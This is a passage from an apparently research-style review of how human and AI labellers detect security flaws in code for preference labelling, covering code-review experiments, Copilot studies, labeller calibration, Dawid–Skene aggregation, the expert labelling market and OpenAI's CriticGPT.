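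Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Paul notes in *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects* that Chromium, Mozilla and Qt all require code review but still report many vulnerabilities after release. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without review. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs, and another study, which found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. The code may have had few such flaws, or reviewers may rarely have looked for them.

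### A famous attack and an obscure one

In the holiday experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers find a flaw more easily when it matches a well-known attack. They recruited programmers online and did not tell them that the study was about security. Of the 146 whose answers they used, 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

Each participant reviewed one of two versions of the code, about 140 lines long, chosen at random. One version pasted an employee's identification number into a database command, which allowed SQL injection, as in the customer look-up described earlier. The other accepted a negative number of days. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and both are simple to fix. However, SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in jokes, while the negative-number flaw has no famous example.

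| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it on the first reading | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the first reading of the second version, but 14 of 66 is 21%.)

Braz and colleagues describe reviewers as seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the negative number. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of reviewers who found the flaw divided by the number who missed it. The odds were 52/28, or 1.86, for the SQL injection and 14/52, or 0.27, for the negative number, a ratio of 6.9. By probability, reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection.

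The code also contained an ordinary bug with no security consequences, which let the researchers check whether one group had been more careful. About half of each group found it (49% of the SQL injection group and 56% of the negative number group), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not detect a link between finding the ordinary bug and finding the vulnerability, so labellers who are good at finding ordinary bugs may be no better than others at finding vulnerabilities.

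After the first reading, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection then found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Some of the others mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In total, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the flaw in their code.

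Participants got the warning when they read the code a second time, so some might have found the flaw on that reading even without the warning. But many of those who found the SQL injection late said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

If labellers notice well-known attacks much more often than obscure ones, their labels will train a generator unevenly. It may learn to avoid SQL injection but not to put limits on numbers.

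### Asking reviewers to look for security

In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues avoided the problem of the second reading by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups with different instructions. All reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users, which wrote the password to the error log and used MD5.

The first group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the second group that they were interested in security problems and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same information and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items based on a guide from OWASP, an organisation that promotes secure software. The other group's had seven items, all relevant to this code.

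| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that asking reviewers to focus on security "increases eight times the probability" of detection, but their results section shows that this is again a ratio of odds. Each reviewer had two flaws to find. The 33 reviewers without security instructions made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%), and the 41 with security instructions but no checklist made 44 of 82 (54%). With the instructions, the odds of detection were about 8.4 times as high (44/38 compared with 8/58),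 but the probability was about 4.5 times as high.

The increase also differed greatly between the flaws, which the average does not show. The share of reviewers who found the password in the log rose from 3% to 46%, or about 15-fold, although this ratio is very uncertain because only one reviewer in the first group found it. The share who found the use of MD5 rose from 21% to 61%, or about threefold.

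The reviewers' explanations suggest why. Those in the first group who missed the password in the log mostly said they were focused on something else or had overlooked the line. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge. Reviewers can redirect their attention when instructed to, but they still need to know that MD5 is weak to recognize the flaw.

Years of professional development did not predict who found either flaw, just as length of experience was a poor guide in 2013. Programmers who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code were more likely to find the password in the log, and also the planted flaw in the holiday experiment.

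Even with instructions, more than half of the reviewers missed the password in the log. Braz and colleagues do not report how often reviewers flagged harmless code, which they would have done more often if the instructions made them more suspicious of everything.

### Two different questions for labellers

A labeller asked which of two programs they prefer is much like a reviewer who hasn't been told to look for security problems. Asking which program is more secure in effect gives the labeller that instruction, and can produce the opposite label for the same pair.

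Suppose labellers compare a tidy program with a vulnerability to a less tidy but safe one. Those who notice the vulnerability choose the safe program, and 60% of the others choose the tidy one. The table uses the detection rates from the 2022 experiment, and its last column gives the safe program's lead under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Question | Notice the flaw | Choose the unsafe program | Safe program's lead in score |
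|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 12% | 53% | −0.11 |
| Which is more secure? | 54% | 28% | 0.96 |

The programs and the people are the same, but the reward model learns to score the unsafe program slightly higher with the first question and the safe program clearly higher with the second.

The real effect could be smaller or larger, because the reviewers in the experiment read a single piece of code instead of comparing two. Seeing a safe version beside an unsafe one might draw attention to the relevant line. But the developers who compared the security pairs in CodePrefBench still called about three quarters of them equally secure, so asking about security evidently isn't enough when labellers don't recognise the flaw.

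Preference labels would measure something different from security labels even if labellers noticed every flaw. A preference label depends on both what the labeller noticed and how much they cared about it, whereas a security label should depend only on what they noticed. For example, a programmer who wants a quick script for their own computer may see a vulnerability and still reasonably prefer the tidier program.

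Developers who want both preference and security labels should probably ask for the preference first. Searching for vulnerabilities may lead labellers to give security more weight in their preference than they otherwise would.

### Why the security checklists added so little

The checklist result is surprising because checklists seemed to help with medical images. In MAGIC, a dermatologist's detailed checklists led to more useful generated images than one-sentence descriptions did.

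Part of the explanation may be that the studies made different comparisons. Braz and colleagues compared reviewers who had a checklist with reviewers who had already been told to look for security problems. If a checklist helps mainly by reminding people about security, the instruction had already done that. Both checklist groups did far better than the reviewers with no security instructions.

The lists also contained different kinds of questions. GPT-4o can answer "is the rash pink to red?" from one picture. To judge whether a program protects passwords well, a reviewer has to find the right line among 160 and know that MD5 is weak. A reviewer who believes MD5 is a good choice can tick the item without noticing the flaw. Four of the reviewers who found MD5 said the checklist was not specific enough to help. A more specific item, such as "does the code use MD5?", would need no expertise,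 but a static analyser could answer it just as well.

People may also use a checklist less thoroughly than an AI model does. GPT-4o had to answer every item for every image. The reviewers received a warning if they left items unanswered, but a few said they had read the list only after finishing the review or had not considered it at all. Of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and ten of those said they could have found the flaws without it.

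The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The tailored checklist group found the MD5 flaw seven percentage points more often than the group with instructions alone. With 41 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 28. The two groups found the password in the log equally often, but the uncertainty is just as large.

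### Writing code with an AI assistant

People who write code with an AI assistant also review code, because they decide whether to keep what the assistant suggests. In *Understanding and Improving Secure Development from a Human-Centered Perspective*, Fulton compared people who wrote code from scratch with people who read or repaired existing code. The types of vulnerability people introduced were similar to those they failed to identify. Experiments on writing code can therefore give some idea of what labellers will miss, although writing also tests other skills.

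The best-known of these experiments is by Perry and colleagues. According to Andročec's summary, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) did not find the same effect on security.

Asare and colleagues asked 25 participants (19 graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals) to write secure code for two problems in the language C, with an hour for each. Each participant solved one problem with GitHub Copilot and the other without it. Two reviewers then checked each solution by hand against a list of possible weaknesses, 11 for the first problem and 12 for the second. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96.

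The first problem was a function for signing in to an application. The typical (median) solution had two of the 11 weaknesses, with or without Copilot. The second problem, a function for processing a file of transactions, took longer and led to more mistakes. The median solution had 5.5 of 12 weaknesses with Copilot and 7 without. Neither comparison was statistically significant, so the apparent benefit on the harder problem may be due to chance.

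Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security and try to get any solution to work, whereas pressure doesn't make Copilot's suggestions worse. The researchers' selection of solutions could also have affected the result. They analysed only programs that passed a basic test, which left 18 solutions to the harder problem. If Copilot helped weaker programmers pass this test, the analysis would include their code but exclude code from similar programmers without Copilot, which would make Copilot look worse than it was.

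The difference from Perry and colleagues' result could come from the tasks. Their 47 participants had two hours for six short problems in Python, JavaScript and C, some of which required encryption or message signing. In those problems, the security of the whole solution can depend on one suggested line, and a participant who doesn't know which encryption settings are safe has little reason to reject it. The problems in the Copilot study involved more ordinary programming, with many separate chances to make a mistake, so a good suggestion in one place could make up for a bad one elsewhere.

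The shorter time limit may also have encouraged people to accept suggestions without checking them. In a third experiment, which Asare and colleagues attribute to Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The assistant had only a small effect on security and helped them write working code.

Differences between participants are a less convincing explanation. Perry and Asare both sampled students and professionals, while Sandoval sampled only students. But 19 of the 25 people in the Copilot study were using Copilot for the first time, and more experienced users might have treated its suggestions differently. The study's participants accepted about 84% of the suggestions and later edited about a fifth of those.

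On the harder Copilot problem, people without Copilot were less confident that their code was secure, and their code did tend to have more weaknesses. But on the easier problem, there was no clear relationship between confidence and security. As in CodePrefBench, confidence is a poor guide to which security judgements to trust.

All three experiments used assistants based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, so they provide little evidence about how secure current assistants' code is. But it is still hard to judge a suggestion without fully understanding it.

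In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that measures this difficulty more directly. Participants repair a vulnerable program, by hand or with an AI assistant, and can run a set of visible tests as often as they like. After participants submit a repair, the researchers run hidden tests that try other versions of the attack. The researchers call a repair a "fake fix" if it makes the program work but fails a security test.

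In a pilot, eight PhD students made 16 repairs by hand and 16 with GPT-4o mini. Nine of the manual repairs worked, but two of those were fake fixes, meaning they worked but were not secure. Eight of the assisted repairs worked, and all eight were secure. Biolo and colleagues had expected the opposite, but the sample is far too small to support a conclusion, and they plan to repeat the experiment with 60 freelance developers. Hidden tests of this kind could also provide reference answers for preference labels, since they would show when a labeller has wrongly preferred a fake fix.

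### Judging AI-written repairs

Iannone and colleagues had people choose between two working AI-written repairs for each of four vulnerabilities. The experiment also tested whether their choices depended on who they thought wrote the code.

Each pair contained one repair by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The participants were 79 master's students, most of whom had attended at least one course on security, and 14 professionals. They read the affected code and a description of the vulnerability, but the researchers did not point out the faulty lines. Participants knew that both repairs had passed the relevant tests.

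After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one repair and an AI model the other. They attributed the chosen repair to the AI model for two of the four pairs and to the person for the other two. Participants could then change their choice.

| Supposed author of the chosen repair | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
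| A person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| An AI model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The 6% who switched away from a repair they were told a human wrote show how often people change their minds for other reasons, such as a second look at the code. Falsely telling people that an AI wrote the repair therefore changed about one choice in nine. The code was the same in both cases, so a developer can't use these changes to judge which repair is better.

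The professionals showed no such bias, but there were only 14 of them. Even if they tended to switch away from supposedly AI-written repairs as often as the students did, there would be about an 8% chance of two or fewer switches in 28 choices. The result suggests, though not strongly, that professionals care less about who wrote the code.

The participants' explanations would not have shown that most of the switches were reactions to the author. More than 70% of the explanations after the second choice did not mention who had written the repairs, including those for 25 of the 44 switches. In some of those 25 cases, the participant may really have reconsidered the code. Developers can avoid the problem by not telling labellers whether a person or a model wrote each program, although a few participants claimed they could tell from the style.

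Some participants also saw flaws that probably weren't there. One rejected a repair because it "still seems to have a security vulnerability" and an attacker could probably get round it, although both repairs had passed the researchers' checks. In 79 of the 372 explanations for the first choice (21%), participants said their chosen repair fixed the vulnerability adequately or more adequately than the other. A reward model trained on these choices would learn from such beliefs as if they were correct.

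The professionals mentioned security as a reason for their first choice in 27% of answers, compared with 49% for the students. They mentioned good coding practices more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the tests and considered other qualities instead. If so, telling labellers that a program has passed its tests could make them less likely to look for vulnerabilities, even when the tests cover only ordinary use. An experiment could check this by telling only half of the labellers about the test results and including some repairs that don't work.

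## Choosing, testing and combining expert labellers

More than half of the programmers in the 2022 review experiment missed a password in an error log, even when told to look for security problems. A developer who wants useful labels about facts that are easy to miss therefore has to choose labellers who can spot them, then combine their answers without losing what they found. The knowledge a labeller needs depends on the question.

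| Judgement | What the labeller needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Ordinary sight | Repeat some pairs and see whether the answers hold |
| Visible faults | Training in the rubric | Items with known answers |
| Clinical plausibility | The right specialty for the image | Cases with a confirmed diagnosis, some of them altered |
| Security of code | Practice in finding and exploiting flaws | Planted flaws mixed with sound code |

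Clinical and security expertise is narrow. A dermatologist is not an expert in brain scans, and a programmer who knows web attacks well may not recognise a memory error in C.

### Credentials and measured skill

Developers can select experts by their qualifications or by their results on a test. The studies of radiologists and programmers found that years of experience are a poor guide, although the right specialty did help the radiologists. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* reports that seniority also had no reliable effect on family doctors' accuracy when they diagnosed written cases.

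*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) directly compared credentials with measured skill. Labellers sorted ultrasound clips by whether they showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. Six specialists labelled 198 test clips, and their majority label became the reference answer. Individual specialists matched it 85.0% of the time on average, with a range of 77.2% to 90.9%.

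Anyone with an iPhone could label the same clips in an app that awarded small prizes. The app included some clips with known answers and counted a user's opinion only if the user had been right on at least 80% of the last 50 such clips. Of 426 users, 114 qualified at some point, and their majority opinion matched the reference on 87.9% of the clips. Medical experience was a weak predictor of who would qualify, since 53% of those who qualified had it, compared with 45% of all users.

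The result somewhat overstates the crowd's skill. Seventy per cent of the clips had no B-lines, so answering "no B-lines" every time would have scored 70%. On clips with separate streaks, the hardest kind, the crowd matched the reference only 50% of the time and the average specialist 63.9%, though with 36 such clips the difference could be due to chance. When all three classes counted equally, the specialists were slightly ahead, at 78.2% to 76.1%. However, each specialist had helped to set the reference answer. When each was scored against the other five instead, the specialists' overall average fell to 80.8%, compared with the crowd's 87.4%.

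Credentials are still an easy first filter, as long as a test follows. *On the construction of a large-scale database*, a project to label lung scans, recruited eight doctors training in nuclear medicine and dropped five, some for unsatisfactory labels and others because of their schedules. *SIQA* (2026), a benchmark of scientific images, started with 17 people who had a scientific background. Each rated 30 images, and only those whose ratings correlated above 0.8 with the senior labellers' consensus could continue. Labellers had to rest for half an hour after each hour of work.

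### Known answers, planted flaws and repeated items

Short tests often select the wrong people. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used ten-item tests, which 24 of 33 crowd workers passed. The table shows how often labellers of different skill levels would pass a test with an 80% pass mark.

| True accuracy | Pass with 10 items | Pass with 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

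A ten-item test admits more than a third of the labellers who are right only 70% of the time. Developers can lengthen the test with little extra work by mixing items with known answers into the real work, as the ultrasound app did. This also prevents labellers from trying hard only on the test items.

A test for rare faults needs both flawed and sound programs, so that it measures misses and false alarms. Measuring either rate well takes many items. If a reviewer finds 3 of 10 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be from about 7% to 65%. About 80 planted flaws would narrow this to roughly 10 percentage points either way.

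Repeated items test consistency without needing a reference answer, so they are the main check on labels about taste. For factual questions, a labeller's consistency also limits how accurate the labeller can be. If a labeller choosing between two answers gives the same one only 80% of the time when an item is repeated, and doesn't remember the first answer, the labeller can be right at most about 89% of the time. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe will approve it every time. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* found that an untrained crowd labelled skin images with high repeatability, but on a small set that the researchers had chosen for its clear examples.

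### Correcting overconfidence

Labellers can also state how confident they are, but this helps only if developers know how accurate each person is at a given level of confidence. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, asked 400 online workers for the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate leukaemia. The cell was a blast only 68% of the time when workers answered 100%, and 28% of the time when they answered 0%.

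The researchers used each worker's answers on cells with known types to correct the rest, with this formula:

log-odds of corrected answer = α × log-odds of stated answer + β

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An α below 1 moves an overconfident person's answers towards 50%, and β corrects a tendency to favour one answer. For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0, 80% becomes 67%.

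Correction hardly changed the accuracy of individual workers, which stayed at about 65%, but it improved the crowd's average by reducing the influence of overconfident people. For example, if one labeller gives a 95% chance of "blast" and two careful ones give 35%, the average is 55% and the crowd's answer is "blast". If the first labeller's record gives an α of 0.2, correction lowers the 95% to 64% and the average to 45%, which changes the crowd's answer.

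The crowd's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.1% among the online workers. In a second experiment, with users of the same app as in the ultrasound study, it rose from 88.3% to 96.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from cells that were not blasts, where accuracy rose from 76.7% to 94.0%. These users, many of them medical students, tended to choose the more alarming answer. More votes would not have removed a bias that most of them shared, but it could be detected from the items with known answers. For the online workers, six known items each gave most of the benefit.

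Three specialists had agreed on every image, so real ambiguity had little effect. The method also needs confidence to vary with accuracy. If it doesn't, the best correction is to ignore confidence. Among the family doctors, higher confidence went with higher accuracy in one dataset but not in another. The developers in CodePrefBench were highly confident about nearly every security pair.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

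Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate labellers' error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind, but researchers now use the method widely to combine labels. It starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority verdicts, and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

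1. Treat the current answers as true, and calculate how often each labeller gives each label to each kind of item.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For example, reviewers A, B and C each read the same 2,000 programs and report whether they see a vulnerability. Majority voting marks 182 programs as flawed. If those verdicts were true, A would have found 94% of the flaws, and B and C 61% each. With these rates, a program that only A reported has an 11% chance of being flawed, compared with 3% for one that only B reported. A's reports therefore count for more in the next round, which raises the estimate of A's skill relative to the others'. After many rounds, the method settles on the following picture. A fifth of the programs are flawed, A finds 80% of the flaws, B and C find 30% each,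 and each raises false alarms on 5% of sound programs. (The counts in this example were calculated from those rates, so the method has recovered the truth.)

| Who reported a flaw | Programs | Majority verdict | Estimated chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 29 | Flawed | 99% |
| A and one other | 142 | Flawed | 95% |
| B and C | 11 | Flawed | 65% |
| Only A | 229 | Sound | 68% |
| Only B or only C | 178 | Sound | 19% |
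| Nobody | 1,411 | Sound | 3% |

The 68% probability that a program reported only by A is flawed comes from comparing two explanations. The program may be flawed and the other two labellers may have missed it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.078. Or the program may be sound and A may be wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.036. The first is 68% of the total. Majority voting finds 170 of the 400 flawed programs, with 12 false alarms. Dawid–Skene also flags programs that only A reported, so it finds about 327, with 84 false alarms.

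With two possible answers, the method needs at least three labellers. Three reviewers can give eight combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. These match the seven unknowns: the share of flawed programs and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers would supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets out this case and its main condition, that labellers make errors independently of one another for a given true answer.

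*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on 1,500 simulated items and 12 simulated labellers (five good, five mediocre and two unreliable or worse). Dawid–Skene was six to seven points more accurate. Its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when labellers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as people do with vulnerabilities. The simulated labellers made their errors independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes, but real labellers may not.

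The same counts would fit equally well if "flawed" and "sound" swapped places and every reviewer were usually wrong. Developers have to either assume that reviewers do better than chance or fix some answers in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video and audio, fixed the answers for a trusted set of items.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that each item has one true answer, which makes it unsuitable for judgements of taste. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to safety labels, where people hold different views. The method treated the disagreement as error and estimated that labellers recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time. *AGORA* (2026) shows a related problem with qualities that vary continuously, such as sharpness. Forcing them into a few classes leaves an error that labelling more items doesn't reduce.

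### Majority or any reviewer

A developer who lacks the data to estimate labellers' error rates has to choose a rule for combining their labels in advance. Majority voting works badly for flaws that most labellers miss. Suppose each of three reviewers independently finds a flaw with probability 0.3. A majority finds the flaw with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 22%, while at least one reviewer finds it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

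| Rule | Flaws found | False alarms on sound code |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% |
| At least one of three | 66% | 27% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | 0.1% |
| At least three of nine | 54% | 5% |
| At least two of nine | 80% | 23% |

Requiring a majority of three reviewers to report a flaw catches fewer flaws than relying on one reviewer, and requiring a majority of nine catches fewer still. A lower threshold makes better use of extra reviewers. Requiring two reports from nine reviewers catches more flaws than requiring one from three, with fewer false alarms. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested threshold rules of this kind, called quorums, on radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. Majority, quorum and weighted quorum rules all found more cancers than single radiologists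 did, with fewer false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed, a majority vote of three labellers finds 22 of them and raises 25 false alarms. Flagging a program when any of the three reports a flaw finds 66 and raises 244 false alarms, or about five more false alarms for each extra flaw found. This works badly if the flags become labels directly, because four in five would be wrong, but it works well if someone then checks each one, for example by attacking the program. For questions of taste, no threshold is right, and developers should keep the full split of votes.

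OpenAI used the any-reviewer rule to clean up SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models repair real software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers first had to pass a qualifying test built from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then judged each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI used the most severe label. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers found that 61.1% of all the tasks had tests that might fail a correct repair. OpenAI accepted that the rule would remove some good tasks.

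The rule may have greatly affected these numbers. If each developer had independently objected to the tests in 27% of tasks, at least one of three would have objected in 61% of tasks, but a majority in only 18%. The actual share for a majority was probably higher, because more than one developer would object to a real fault.

### Shared blind spots

Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are of a kind none of the reviewers has learned to recognise, and each reviewer finds 60% of the rest. Each finds 30% of all flaws, but adding reviewers helps much less than it would if their misses were independent.

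| Rule | Independent misses | Half the flaws invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 22% | 32% |
| At least one of three | 66% | 47% |
| At least one of nine | 96% | 50% |

No number of such reviewers can find more than half of the flaws. Dawid–Skene would not reveal the problem, because flaws that no reviewer can see look the same as sound code in the data. The method would count them as sound and estimate that each reviewer finds 60% of flaws, when the true figure is 30%.

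Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* found this pattern among programmers in the 1980s. Some engineers had hoped to make software safer by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. The 27 versions tested were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

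Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, although three developers had passed each one. In one task, the tests require a specific function name that the description never mentions. To notice this, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that uses a different name, much as a security reviewer has to imagine an attack.

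The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16% of the full set would be faulty. The later engineers may also have applied a stricter standard, so shared blind spots are probably only part of the explanation.

Evidence from ordinary code review is mixed on whether more reviewers catch more security flaws. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016), a study of the Chromium browser, found that reviews by more than two people caught more security issues, but that reviewers still mostly missed some kinds. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) found that files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable. Risky files probably attract more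 reviewers, so this need not mean that extra reviewers do harm.

Developers can reduce shared blind spots by recruiting people with different training and by planting obscure flaws as well as well-known ones. They should also collect each labeller's opinion before showing them anyone else's. In a later audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers judged each task independently before seeing an AI tool's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

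### The market for experts

AI companies now hire experts on a large scale, often through agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that one agency, Mercor, places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of the professionals is a hospital paediatrician who works ten hours a week.

Mercor's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. In spring 2026, Staton reported in the *Financial Times* that Mercor was paying some 30,000 experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $95 an hour and up to $375 for radiologists. Mercor now reports paying more than $4 million a day and $90 an hour. The growth since the spring has therefore come from more hours of work, about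 44,000 a day compared with 21,000, rather than higher hourly pay.

Mercor also advertises a network of more than five million experts, but $4 million a day split among them would be only 80 cents each. Most of them can't be working on a given day, so few may be available in a particular specialty.

Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to graduates who pass a three-minute interview with an AI model and a paid assessment. Public figures for security specialists are scarcer. The closest comparison is AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, a listing for checking software changes made by AI agents.

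### When a few expert labels are worth more

Hourly pay is a poor guide to the cost of a label, because some judgements take seconds and others take many minutes. The table combines labelling times from three of the studies above with the top rates just given.

| Label | Time | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of B-lines in an ultrasound clip | 15 seconds | $375 | $1.60 |
| Marked-up lung scan | 3.5 minutes | $375 | $22 |
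| More secure of two short programs | 9 minutes | $100 | $15 |

The last figure is for one developer's verdict, whether or not it is correct. At the same rate of $100 an hour, the two hours of work behind each correct security verdict in CodePrefBench would cost $200. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that medical imaging studies rarely report labelling time or cost, so such estimates are rough.

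Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that limited money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

To match one expert who is right 90% of the time, a developer needs a majority vote of 9 independent general labellers who are each right 70% of the time, about 40 who are right 60%, or about 160 who are right 55%. Extra labellers don't help when most of them are wrong. The crowd in the ultrasound study averaged 41 opinions per clip but matched the specialists' verdict on only half of the clips with separate streaks.

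The crowd was good value for the easier clips. Prizes cost $1,100, or about 3 cents for each opinion that counted. Seven such opinions per clip gave nearly the full accuracy for about 22 cents, excluding the cost of running the app and of the experts who labelled the training clips.

Expert labels can also contain more detail. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* (Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated teams that marked the contents of surgical images. Medical labellers could name eight things, such as the liver or a particular tool, while non-medical labellers could only distinguish organs, tissue, tools and background. Adding one medical labeller improved the trained model's score by up to 9.3%, compared with 6.9% for adding three non-medical ones. At those rates, the medical labeller is better value even at three times the pay. Neither kind of simulated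 labeller made mistakes, so the advantage came entirely from the finer detail.

Developers can also combine general labellers and experts. When at least 80% of the crowd agreed on an ultrasound clip, its answer matched the specialists' 96% of the time, so Duggan and colleagues suggest sending only the disputed clips to experts. This approach would work less well for security flaws, because general labellers often agree that a program is safe when none of them has seen the flaw, so experts would also need to check a random sample of the undisputed programs.

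## AI models as assistants or substitutes for labellers

Experts are expensive and generalists miss many important flaws, so developers also use AI models to produce labels. How developers divide the work between people and models determines what people can still correct.

| Arrangement | Errors a person can still catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A model criticises each output and a person decides | Invented problems, and flaws the person sees without help | Flaws that both miss, and invented problems that sound right |
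| A model labels everything and a person checks a sample | Frequent errors of a kind the checker can recognise | Rare errors, and flaws the checker can't see |
| A model or tool labels alone | None in the labels, only faults in the finished generator | Every error in the model or tool |

Checking a sample of labels can miss rare errors. If 1 label in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 26%. Checkers can also miss errors that are in the sample. If 1 label in 100 is wrong, a checker who recognises only 30% of errors would find none in 41% of samples of 300.

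GPT-4o worked alone when it applied a dermatologist's checklist to skin images, and the experts judged only what the trained generator produced.

### CriticGPT and its human partners

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to help labellers find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT reads a request and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

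To train the critic model, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic was then trained to write critiques that scored highly. When the researchers left out the planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

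In one example, a function was supposed to open files only from a single permitted folder, but ChatGPT's code checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT wrote a comment explaining that this check is insecure and suggesting a more reliable one.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors who wrote critiques for comparison. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs.

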